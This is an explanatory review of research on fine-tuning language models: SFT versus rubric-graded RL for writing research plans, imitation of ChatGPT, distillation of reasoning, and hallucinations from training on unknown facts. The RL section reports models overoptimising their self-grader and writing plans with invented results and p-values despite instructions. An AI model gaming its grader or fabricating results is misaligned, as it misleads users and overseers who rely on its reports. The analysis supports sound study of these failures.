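One goal is to develop a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some of its ten criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others are things a good researcher would think of unprompted, such as a rule for when to stop revising. For each criterion, a judge model checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it is specific, well justified, free of overlooked flaws, and no more expensive than necessary. The criterion counts as satisfied only if the judge finds no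 violations. A plan's score is the share of criteria it satisfies.

This is a harsh standard, and the absolute scores mean little. Human experts who graded plans from a larger model marked 73.8% of the criteria as satisfied, while Claude-4-Sonnet gave the same model 23.2% on the full test set. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

### A better loss and worse plans

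The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. With Claude-4-Sonnet as the grader, its plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria before SFT and 3.4% after, while the reference plans satisfied 24.1%. The margins of error are all below one percentage point. Because the model ended up below both its references and its own starting level, faithful imitation of mediocre references can't be the whole explanation.

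The training itself went well. Goel and colleagues tried four learning rates and four batch sizes, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on reference plans held out from training. That loss fell from 1.984 to 1.127, and the corresponding perplexity from 7.3 to 3.1. The probability the model typically assigned to the next token of an unseen reference plan rose from 0.14 to 0.32.

Choosing the fine-tuned model's checkpoint by loss may have made the result look worse. This method picks the checkpoint that best predicts the reference plans, but an earlier one might have written better plans. Goel and colleagues used rubric scores to decide when to stop training their RL models, which gives RL some advantage in the comparison.

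Claude-4-Sonnet is also a rather unreliable judge. When Goel and colleagues asked it which of two plans was better overall, it agreed with the majority of experts 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking. No expert rated the SFT-trained model's plans.

The drop is still credible. The grading prompt includes the reference plan and describes it as the work of an expert, so a judge that rewarded resemblance to it would have favoured the fine-tuned model. Goel and colleagues also ran side-by-side comparisons in which the judges saw neither the rubric nor the reference. The SFT model lost to an RL-trained version of the same model 97.7% of the time and averaged 3.93 out of 10. On that scale, a 3 means the plan would do a graduate student more harm than good. The starting model averaged 6.05 against an RL-trained opponent.

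### What the model copied and what it dropped

Goel and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model copied the style of the reference plans, down to their first word, but failed to follow even requirements that the goal stated explicitly. They print plans from several versions of the model for one goal. The goal is to test whether a language model learns school maths better from data that includes mistakes and their corrections than from the same amount of error-free data. The starting model's plan met four of the ten criteria, and the fine-tuned model's met two.

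This example is poor evidence of copying, because both plans begin with "To" and the reference plan isn't printed with them. The SFT plan does open by repeating the goal almost word for word, followed by "we will design an experiment". A plan Maverick wrote for the tool-documentation goal opens in much the same way.

The loss of content is easier to see. The goal requires the experiment to control for the number of training tokens and "other relevant parameters". The starting model's plan keeps the architecture, learning rate, batch size and optimiser identical. The SFT plan makes the number of tokens "roughly the same" and doesn't mention the other settings. It tests school maths on "the arXiv dataset", although arXiv is a repository of research papers. Its data pairs a wrong answer with a right one, whereas the rubric requires mistakes within the steps of a solution. The starting model's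 plan also varies the proportion of data with mistakes, which the SFT plan doesn't do.

The mention of the arXiv dataset may be a side effect of training on the references. A summary of a paper names particular models and datasets because the researchers used them. A model trained on such summaries can learn to name a dataset at the same point in a plan, but it has no paper to take the name from.

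### Why the plans got worse

Goel and colleagues did not test why SFT failed, but there is a strong clue in their benchmark of how well various models write plans without seeing the paper. On the machine learning test set, Claude-4-Sonnet, one of three judges, scored Llama-4-Maverick at 5.7% and Qwen3-4B, before any fine-tuning, at 13.9%. The other two judges, GPT-5-Thinking and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, also placed Maverick below Qwen. Maverick's reference plans were good because it could see the paper and the rubric, but without them it was a worse planner than Qwen, the model being trained on its plans.

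SFT could pass on Maverick's writing habits but not its access to the paper. A model that fully absorbed those habits might score about as well as Maverick does without the paper, and 3.4% is not far from 5.7%, though the two scores come from different sets of goals. The missing access probably explains much of why the plans got worse. Training on plans from a strong planner that had not seen the paper would test this.

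Goel and colleagues suggest instead that copying Maverick's style and wording "perhaps" lowered the validation loss while the content got worse. That is consistent with how SFT loss works, since a model can lower it a great deal by learning stock phrases. But this explains the better loss more easily than the worse plans, because learning new phrases doesn't by itself require a model to get worse at controlling experiments.

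The forgetting might come from training on text that the model would not have written. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT puts too much weight on reference tokens to which the model gives a low probability. A language model computes each token's probability p from a score, and the SFT loss pushes the reference token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.99 when p is 0.01, and 0.5 when p is 0.5. The paper proposes multiplying each token's loss by p, treated as a constant. This reduces the two pushes to about 0.01 and 0.25, so the least likely tokens have little effect. But those tokens may be what the model needed to learn, such as a control it would not have included.

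Goel and colleagues cite this paper for a similar finding that SFT harms long outputs. In their appendix, they credit the same observation to a different paper, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* by Ye and colleagues. They give no figures from either, so the citations add little to their own result.

### Reinforcement learning with a rubric

The method that worked uses the same goals and rubrics, but the model learns from plans it writes itself, eight for each goal. A grader, which in the basic version is a frozen copy of the starting model, receives one of these plans along with the goal, the rubric and the reference plan. It first lists the weaknesses of the model's plan, then checks the plan against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers around it. The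 word limit is there because longer plans tend to meet more criteria and judge models score longer plans higher.

Training then compares each plan's reward with the average for all eight. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.25. Training changes the model's weights to make the three plans above the average more likely and the other five less likely. This algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

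A model can improve by grading its own plans because the grader has the rubric, which the planner is never given, and because checking whether a plan includes a stopping rule is easier than working out that it needs one. The model learns from the paper through scores on its own attempts, so it doesn't have to reproduce details that it could not have predicted.

Goel and colleagues tried several versions of training Qwen3-4B on reference plans. Some included a KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the starting model.

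| Training of Qwen3-4B | Grader | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.0% |
| SFT on reference plans | | 3.4% |
| RL with KL penalty | 4B | 21.7% |
| The same, grader not shown the reference plan | 4B | 20.0% |
| RL with KL penalty | 30B | 23.3% |
| RL without KL penalty | 30B | 29.7% |
| The same, without goal-specific criteria | 30B | 20.9% |
| The same, without general guidelines | 30B | 19.8% |

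Only the runs with a 4B grader are strictly self-grading. In the best run, the grader was a separate 30B Qwen model. The runs with the 30B grader were also twice as long, at 200 steps, so the rise from 21.7% to 23.3% may not come entirely from the better grader. Removing the KL penalty added another 6.4 points and raised the model's score above that of the reference plans.

The 29.7% probably overstates the model's performance. Its printed plan for the school-maths goal satisfied eight of the ten criteria according to Claude-4-Sonnet, but it includes results from an experiment that nobody had run. For example, it states that training on mistakes lowers accuracy by 0.8% on easy problems ("p=0.03"), although the prompt had told the model not to claim any results. Goel and colleagues write that they inspected plans from training without the KL penalty and found fewer unsupported claims, which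 is hard to reconcile with this example.

### Experts and a stronger judge

The human evidence concerns a different model, the 30B Qwen. Goel and colleagues trained it with the same method, using a frozen copy of it as the grader, and hired 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the starting model's. The experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts to a goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's.

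The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 72.5% on soundness. It won only 43.7% on how clear the plan was to carry out, and 36.4% on feasibility, which penalised unnecessary steps and complexity. RL made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The 30B model had no SFT version, so the study supports the RL method but does not confirm that SFT does damage.

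RL has its own proxy objective, the grader's score, and the model eventually overoptimised it. Throughout training of the 30B model, Goel and colleagues also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade the plans, but did not use its scores as a reward. Both graders' scores rose for roughly the first 120 steps. After that, only the self-graded score kept rising, a pattern familiar from RL on learned reward models. Goel and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

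Claude found that the plan for the tool-documentation goal satisfied three criteria at step 40, two at step 180 and one at step 260. The two later plans are crammed with technical detail and invented results, including a 34% reduction in tool failures. Goel and colleagues suspect that the self-grader rewarded these plans because such details made them seem more specific.

The stronger judge, Claude, also rated the plans as becoming less economical in cost and effort, while the self-grader rated them as becoming more so. The experts later confirmed Claude's assessment, and feasibility was the trained model's worst result with them.

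A held-out judge can only catch faults that it recognises, and Claude gave eight out of ten to the plan with the made-up maths results. Its verdict also depends on whether it scores plans against a rubric or compares them side by side. On medical goals, its rubric scores rose from 38.8% for the starting model to 43.5% for a version trained on medical papers, but it preferred the trained model's plan in only 28.5% of side-by-side comparisons. Goel and colleagues also point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a judge and would need human experts.

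### Learning from its own text

Unlike in SFT, the model in the RL runs learned from its own plans, it received a score for each plan, and the score drew on a rubric. Goel and colleagues did not run SFT on the model's own highest-scoring plans, which could have separated these differences. Other researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of the text's source, though mostly on reasoning and factual tasks.

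Training data is "on-policy" if the model being trained generated it in its current state, and "off-policy" if it came from another writer or an earlier version of the model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a fairly clean test that kept the SFT objective the same and changed only the data. The goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in fewer words. When the model trained on fresh samples of its own output throughout, its solutions quickly became shorter and its accuracy held up. When it trained on a fixed dataset, its solutions became only modestly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially. This suggests that the SFT loss can work well when the text comes from the model itself.

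*CroCo* (2026) compares two sources of data for preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when the pairs came from its own outputs. When they came from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the outputs, not to their quality. That may be right, but aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so worse data could be part of the reason.

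*One-Token Rollout* (2025) describes a compromise that treats generating each token during fine-tuning as a small RL step on the model's own output. The method consistently did better than SFT on tests of maths, coding and general reasoning.

One possible mechanism is that unfamiliar text forces larger changes on the model. *MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on text typical of the original model:

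forgetting = loss after fine-tuning − loss before fine-tuning

The hypothesis is that a model needs only very small weight changes to learn tokens to which it already assigns high probability, while learning unlikely tokens changes the weights in ways that disrupt its existing abilities. If so, Maverick's phrasing could have damaged Qwen's planning even where the reference plan's content was sound.

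An experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fits this idea. Ordinary SFT on new facts caused about 10 percentage points of forgetting. Adding a term that kept the model's token probabilities close to its earlier ones cut this to about 3 points, and the model learned the new facts just as quickly. The term worked equally well when it covered only the most likely tokens, but had no effect when it covered random ones. Limiting how far the weights moved did not reproduce the benefit, so the direction of the changes seems to matter more than their size.

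That term is a form of self-distillation, which needs no separate teacher. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher can be the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. With the last option, a model can learn from references without copying them. In a method that Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026, the model first writes an answer to a question. The same model is then given the question and a demonstration, such as a reference answer, and computes probabilities for each token of the answer it wrote. Training moves the model's probabilities without the demonstration towards its probabilities with it.

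For research plans, the demonstration could be Maverick's summary. Qwen would then learn from plans in its own words, which should protect it from Maverick's habits. But self-distillation would not solve the problem of the missing paper, because the copy that sees the summary could still favour details that the unaided model cannot work out, and might teach it to guess them.

A model that learns only from its own text also has trouble learning anything it would never have written. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical comparison of SFT and self-distillation, cites work by Bu and colleagues showing that RL can favour already likely lines of reasoning and suppress rare but useful ones. Goel and colleagues concede that their training may draw out planning abilities the model already had, and that teaching new ones may require a different method.

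### When SFT is still a useful first step

RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. If all eight attempts at a goal score zero, none is better than the average and GRPO has nothing to learn from. SFT can get a model to the point where some attempts succeed. In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes that SFT "teaches form" and recommends getting it to work before starting RL. This advice comes from one engineer's experience, mainly with tasks that a program can check, such as maths and web search.

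The case for SFT is stronger with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) explains that text from an outside expert may conflict with the strong preferences an instruction-tuned model already has about how to respond. A base model doesn't yet have a settled way of responding. When the training data mixed the model's own outputs with an expert's, a base model's reward rose steadily, while instruction-tuned models could become unstable.

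Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, and its plans met some of the criteria. The larger Qwen model followed the required format in more than 99% of samples before any training, so it probably had little left to learn about form from SFT. The rubric also gives partial credit, so it is unlikely that every attempt will score zero. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 4.9%, and RL raised it to 18.5% without any SFT on the reference plans.

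## Copying ChatGPT's answers without its accuracy

Llama-4-Maverick planned poorly when it could not see the paper, so Qwen had little planning skill to learn from it. But a model can also become less accurate by imitating a much stronger one. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Vicuna's makers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own copies to check such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowdworkers rated the copies as competitive with ChatGPT, but the copies did worse on a test of factual questions than the models they were fine-tuned from.

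### Good ratings and flat benchmarks

The team started from three base models: OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. They collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from public chat servers. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens to see whether more imitation data brought them closer to ChatGPT.

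About 70 crowdworkers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon levelled off as the training data grew, but rose with the size of the starting model. GPT-4, used as a judge, produced the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

Some of this approval was justified. The base models often failed to follow instructions, while the copies stayed on task and were therefore more useful.

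However, the copies did not become more knowledgeable. Gudibande and colleagues found that they did no better than their starting models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (short factual questions). Meanwhile, their style moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. The last column of this table compares one ChatGPT answer with another to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for similarity.

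| Likeness to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
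| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After 20 million tokens of training, the copies sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT. By 150 million, they used lists in nearly the same places as ChatGPT would if it answered again. Their benchmark scores did not improve over the same range.

### Why the raters were misled

One of the prompts asked how actor-critic methods, a family of RL algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The copy's answer had the same three parts and the same confident tone, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate. One of its errors was the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the basic algorithm has no critic.

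A reader who doesn't know the subject can tell that both answers are fluent and well organised, but has to look up which one is true. The crowdworkers had no particular expertise and little time. The researchers had removed programming prompts because crowdworkers can't review code reliably, but they can't reliably review many other technical answers either.

This explanation is plausible, but Gudibande and colleagues inferred it from the gap between the ratings and the benchmarks. They did not have experts rate the same pairs of answers, which would have shown how many errors the crowdworkers missed. Some of the gap could also come from the prompts. If many of them asked for things LLaMA could already do, the copies might have deserved their ratings on those prompts and still failed a test of obscure facts. The team recommends both expert raters and harder prompts.

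The drop in Natural Questions scores may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The benchmark counts an answer only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so an imitation model that puts the right name in a chatty sentence can score zero. The researchers attribute such declines to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But format can't easily explain why scores didn't improve on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option.

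### A narrow task was easier to copy

The team also tried imitating ChatGPT on one task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones, with answers of a few words. Training on the generated pairs raised scores on Natural Questions, while training on the broad collection lowered them.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
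|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between ChatGPT and the larger LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying a specific behaviour is far more feasible than broadly matching ChatGPT. They think a broad match would require a vast and varied dataset, far closer in size to the text used in pre-training, the initial training that gives a base model most of its knowledge. Their own dataset was about a thousand times smaller than that text. Using a larger base model improved accuracy much more than adding imitation data did.

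The 6,000 pairs used for the narrow training probably contained few of the answers needed for the test, so much of the gain may have come from LLaMA learning to give short answers and to draw on facts it already had. If so, narrow imitation worked well because LLaMA mostly lacked the right form for its answers, which is what imitation teaches best. This fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract its existing knowledge. They also warn that training a model on answers beyond that knowledge may teach it to guess.

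### Long answers and borrowed phrases

Gudibande and colleagues showed that copies make false statements, but did not show where those statements come from. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) traced many of them to the training set. The researchers fine-tuned several base models, mainly Meta's LLaMA 2, on five collections of instructions and answers. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on factuality, helpfulness and three other qualities. The researchers knew of the trouble with crowdworkers, so for the closer analysis they hired four people with doctorates to check statements against several sources.

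In one study, models copied the length of their training answers. One training set, LIMA, has 1,000 long answers, many from expert forums. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a shortened version of it.

| Training set | Average tokens in training answers | Average tokens in the 7B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (written by an OpenAI model) | 270 | 417 |
| Dolly (written by employees of Databricks) | 358 | 494 |
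| LIMA, shortened | 523 | 542 |
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |

Experts on forums write long answers because they have more to say. A model trained on those answers learns to keep writing whether or not it knows more. The model trained on LIMA often began with correct information and then made things up. Asked for extinct species of bear, it listed more than 20 names, several of them sea lions. The model trained on the shortened answers listed eight, including the polar bear, which is not extinct. Training on shorter answers reduced the number of false statements but did not supply the missing knowledge.

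On average, the shortened answers did help. For the 7B model, helpfulness rose from 2.89 to 3.70 and factuality from 2.94 to 3.16, but depth fell from 2.17 to 2.08. These scores come from models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The worst rambling came from full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

Ghosh and colleagues checked how the base model would have ranked each token that a fine-tuned model produced, given the same preceding text. After LoRA training, the tokens that the base model would not have favoured came mostly at the start of sentences, in words such as "However" and "typically", but after full fine-tuning they came throughout the answer.

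The four evaluators then marked false or useless phrases in the answers. A text search found about 72% of these phrases in the training set. This is weak evidence of copying, because ordinary phrases appear in any large collection and the paper gives no comparable figure for correct phrases. So the evaluators also read the training examples containing these phrases and judged whether the model had borrowed from an example about a similar concept. They concluded that the model had done so for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

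In one case, a user asked about the context in which Suetonius wrote *The Twelve Caesars*. The fully fine-tuned model, trained on Dolly, dated the book to "around 100 B.C.", while the LoRA model correctly placed it in the 2nd century AD. A Dolly answer correctly gives Julius Caesar's birth date as around 100 BC, and the fully fine-tuned model attached that date to a book with "Caesars" in its title.

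The paper calls these links causal, which is too strong. The evaluators judged similarity by eye, and nobody removed the Julius Caesar example and retrained the model to see whether the error disappeared. When they reworded the question, the model answered "August 1800", which was no longer the borrowed date but was still wrong.

### Does LoRA protect what a model knows?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA teaches a model how to begin its answers, that the model relies on its existing knowledge for the rest, and that full fine-tuning damages that knowledge. LoRA scored higher in their tests, but its lead depended heavily on the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples from a mixed collection called Tulu, the 7B model scored 3.48 for factuality after LoRA and 2.13 after full fine-tuning. With 326,000 examples, the scores were 3.72 and 3.35. Full fine-tuning therefore did much less damage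 with more data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it steadily replaces good knowledge with bad.

The training settings may explain part of the difference. The team used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, for both methods, but a rate that suits one can be too high for the other. With Mistral 7B, another base model, full fine-tuning on Dolly scored 1.12 for helpfulness and LoRA scored 3.13, on a scale that starts at 1. The full fine-tuning run probably broke down, so its score is poor evidence about full fine-tuning done well.

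### An adviser trained on false answers

The date in the Caesar example was true where the model had found it, but training answers can also be false from the start. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to advise students who want to study abroad, using 2,274 conversations generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper's fourth version withdraws two earlier claims and adds a comparison with the original Mistral model on 50 held-out prompts.

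Fine-tuning brought the answers closer to Gemini's. SacreBLEU, a standardised form of BLEU, rose from 5.71 to 9.05. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words and so gives credit for synonyms, rose from 0.098 to 0.161. But a blind LLM judge from Anthropic's Claude family preferred the starting model on 46% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model on 18%, with the rest tied. The average accuracy score fell from 2.14 to 1.74 out of 3.

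That is 23 prompts against 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the difference. A bigger worry is that the result depends on one judge, which scored each answer once, and on one training run. Hosen planned to have two people score the answers but did not complete this.

Hosen also checked disputed claims against official sources and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model:

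- Harvard Medical School requires applicants to take the GRE, a general admissions test. (It requires a medical one, the MCAT.)
- International students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. (They generally can't, and their visas require private cover.)
- Applicants can follow certain steps to enter a "Bachelor of Medicine" programme at Stanford. (There isn't one.)
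- Several named scholarships support Brazilian students in Bangladesh. (Hosen could not establish that they exist.)

The starting model made no such error on the same four prompts. It declined to answer only 2 of the 50 prompts, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned model, so refusals don't explain why it avoided these errors.

The count of four to none is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hosen picked the most sensitive cases from 18 prompts on which the judge had scored the models' accuracy differently, and 16 of those favoured the starting model. The check confirms that the judge's preference was justified in these cases, but it can't measure how often either model is wrong.

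All four errors have counterparts in the training answers, although the wording and details differ. In one training answer, international students may be eligible for Medicare after 12 months, and the model changed this to six. Another gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford", which is not the name of Oxford's degree. A third lists Brazil among the countries covered by Commonwealth Scholarships, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth. The GRE claim has only a loose match. The nearest training example contains invented entry requirements for a data science degree that Harvard Medical School doesn't offer.

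These errors came from the way Hosen generated the data. A program filled question templates with random combinations of degrees, universities and countries, and Gemini answered the questions even when the combinations made no sense. Every conversation passed the automated checks, which covered format and duplication but not factual accuracy. In a random sample of 40 training answers, a judge from the same family found a clear factual error in 11, or in 16 if less certain errors count. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

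Hosen attributes the loss of accuracy to the data rather than the training method. That is probably right, but ruling out the method requires correct training answers. Hosen proposes comparing the models on topics where the training answers are right, but has not run this test. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy there too, false training answers can't be the whole explanation.

The adviser also shows that LoRA does not always keep training content out of a model's answers. Hosen trained it with LoRA, and it still learned to assert the kinds of falsehood in its training data. The learning rate was four times as high as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, and the rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds, was twice as high.

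### When copying carries ability across

Copying style alone can be useful. Gudibande and colleagues point out that a developer with a strong base model can teach it to follow instructions the way ChatGPT does without paying people to write examples. The models they trained to imitate ChatGPT also became less toxic as they learned to decline questionable requests the way ChatGPT did.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are the stronger challenge to their pessimism. Since early 2025, researchers have distilled these chains into smaller models and found large gains in mathematics. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a modest amount of SFT, even with LoRA, is enough. Training on chains that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones, whereas shuffling or deleting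 steps lowered it substantially. The smaller model was learning the structure of the reasoning, including when to check a step or go back.

That makes style and ability harder to separate. An overview and a list add no facts to an answer about actor-critic methods, but checking each step of a maths solution can catch a mistake if the model knows enough maths to recognise one. A style can therefore improve quality when it makes the model do useful work before answering.

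Researchers disagree more about whether the student can also learn to solve problems that were previously beyond it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RL and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version could solve problems that the base model failed to solve even after many attempts, but the RL-trained version could not. The paper attributes the distilled version's gains to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

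*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examines the same distilled model and offers a different explanation. DeepSeek had trained the model on up to 800,000 of R1's responses, which probably contained mathematics it had never learned. To separate the effect of new knowledge from that of reasoning patterns, the researchers trained another model on the patterns in a way that should not have introduced new knowledge. That model got more answers right on a typical attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all did not grow. This is the better evidence because it isolates the patterns, and it agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found for facts. Copying can help a model use what it already knows, but to learn more, the model needs training data that contains the missing knowledge, probably in large amounts.

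The choice of teacher also matters. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares students trained on about 6,000 correct solutions from different teachers, and finds that they learned more from R1's solutions than from those of QwQ, another reasoning model. Since all the final answers were correct, the difference must come from the reasoning steps. The paper attributes it to the variety of approaches R1 tries within a solution.

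Distilled students pick up their teachers' mannerisms. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counts words in solutions to a maths competition and finds that the student uses connectives and human-sounding expressions about as often as its teacher, R1. There are also signs that distillation changes more than wording. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies directions in the students' internal activity that are linked to reasoning and unique to the distilled models. Researchers could make a model overthink or reason more directly by pushing its activity along these directions. *Asking Back* (2026) shows that conversational habits, such as ending with a request for clarification, can pass from teacher to student. Two such habits with no wording in common transferred to students from three model families, so copying phrases doesn't fully explain what students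 learn.

A transferred habit helps only where it suits the task. *ReJump* (2025) finds that distilled models explore and verify more than their base models, but also overthink and forget more. As a result, they can do better on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, and worse on MATH-500, a set of standard maths problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measures how closely a model's effort tracks the difficulty that people have with a problem. The average correlation was 0.53 for the instruction-tuned starting models and 0.34 for the distilled ones. This suggests that the distilled models learned to write long chains without learning when a problem needs one, though it doesn't mean that they got more answers wrong.

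Being good at mathematics does not make a model cautious about facts either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) finds that distilled reasoning models declined to answer only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended. They leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts (10.50% against 4.91%).

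## Training on facts the model does not know

Hosen's adviser became less accurate after training on false answers, but training on true answers can also do harm. When an author knows facts that the model doesn't, fine-tuning on the author's specific statements can teach the model to make such statements whether or not it knows the facts. Researchers had suggested this by 2021, and several groups tested it in 2024.

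### Guessing a date of birth

In an invented example, a reference biography begins "Ingrid Halvorsen, born on 14 March 1871, was a Norwegian botanist", and the model's earlier training data never mentioned her. The model can predict that a date comes next, and perhaps the century. If it spreads its probability evenly over every day in a hundred years, the correct date gets a probability of about 1 in 36,500, which adds 10.5 to the loss.

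Now suppose the model puts half its probability on "date of birth unknown" and spreads the rest over the dates. The correct date becomes half as likely, and the loss rises by 0.69. No reference text contains a statement like this, so SFT pushes its probability towards zero. After thousands of biographies, the model gives an exact date for everyone. The date is right for Albert Einstein, because the model had already learned it, but almost certainly wrong for the next obscure botanist, and both sentences sound equally confident. The model can memorise Halvorsen's date with enough passes through the data, but that doesn't help with anybody else's.

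If the reference for Halvorsen were "I don't know when she was born", the same answer would fit every person the model doesn't know, and the model could bring its loss on all of them close to zero. But whoever prepares the data has to find out which people the model doesn't know, because teaching it to say "I don't know" about someone it does know, such as Einstein, would only make it less useful.

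Training on unknown facts could therefore make a model guess about people it never knew. It could also make the model give wrong answers about people it did know. This second effect needs a separate explanation, because a habit of guessing shouldn't matter when the model has the answer.

### What happens to the facts a model already had

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the damage to existing knowledge. They used a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, then used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

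| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Likeliest answer, with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Likeliest answer, with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Only among the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

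They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy fell as the model learned more of the Unknown answers. When half the training questions were Unknown, it dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

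A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across these runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known answers learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown answers learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the training questions are Unknown, learning all of their answers should therefore lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, and the observed drop matched this. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. When all the training questions were Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

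Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all of this decline. Filtering out the Unknown questions made almost no difference if training stopped there, but prevented most of the decline if training continued. Early stopping is the easier remedy, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a mixture of tasks that peak at different times. Very strict filtering can also lower accuracy. A model trained only on HighlyKnown questions reached 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained only on MaybeKnown questions, which gave it practice at recalling facts it recalled less reliably.

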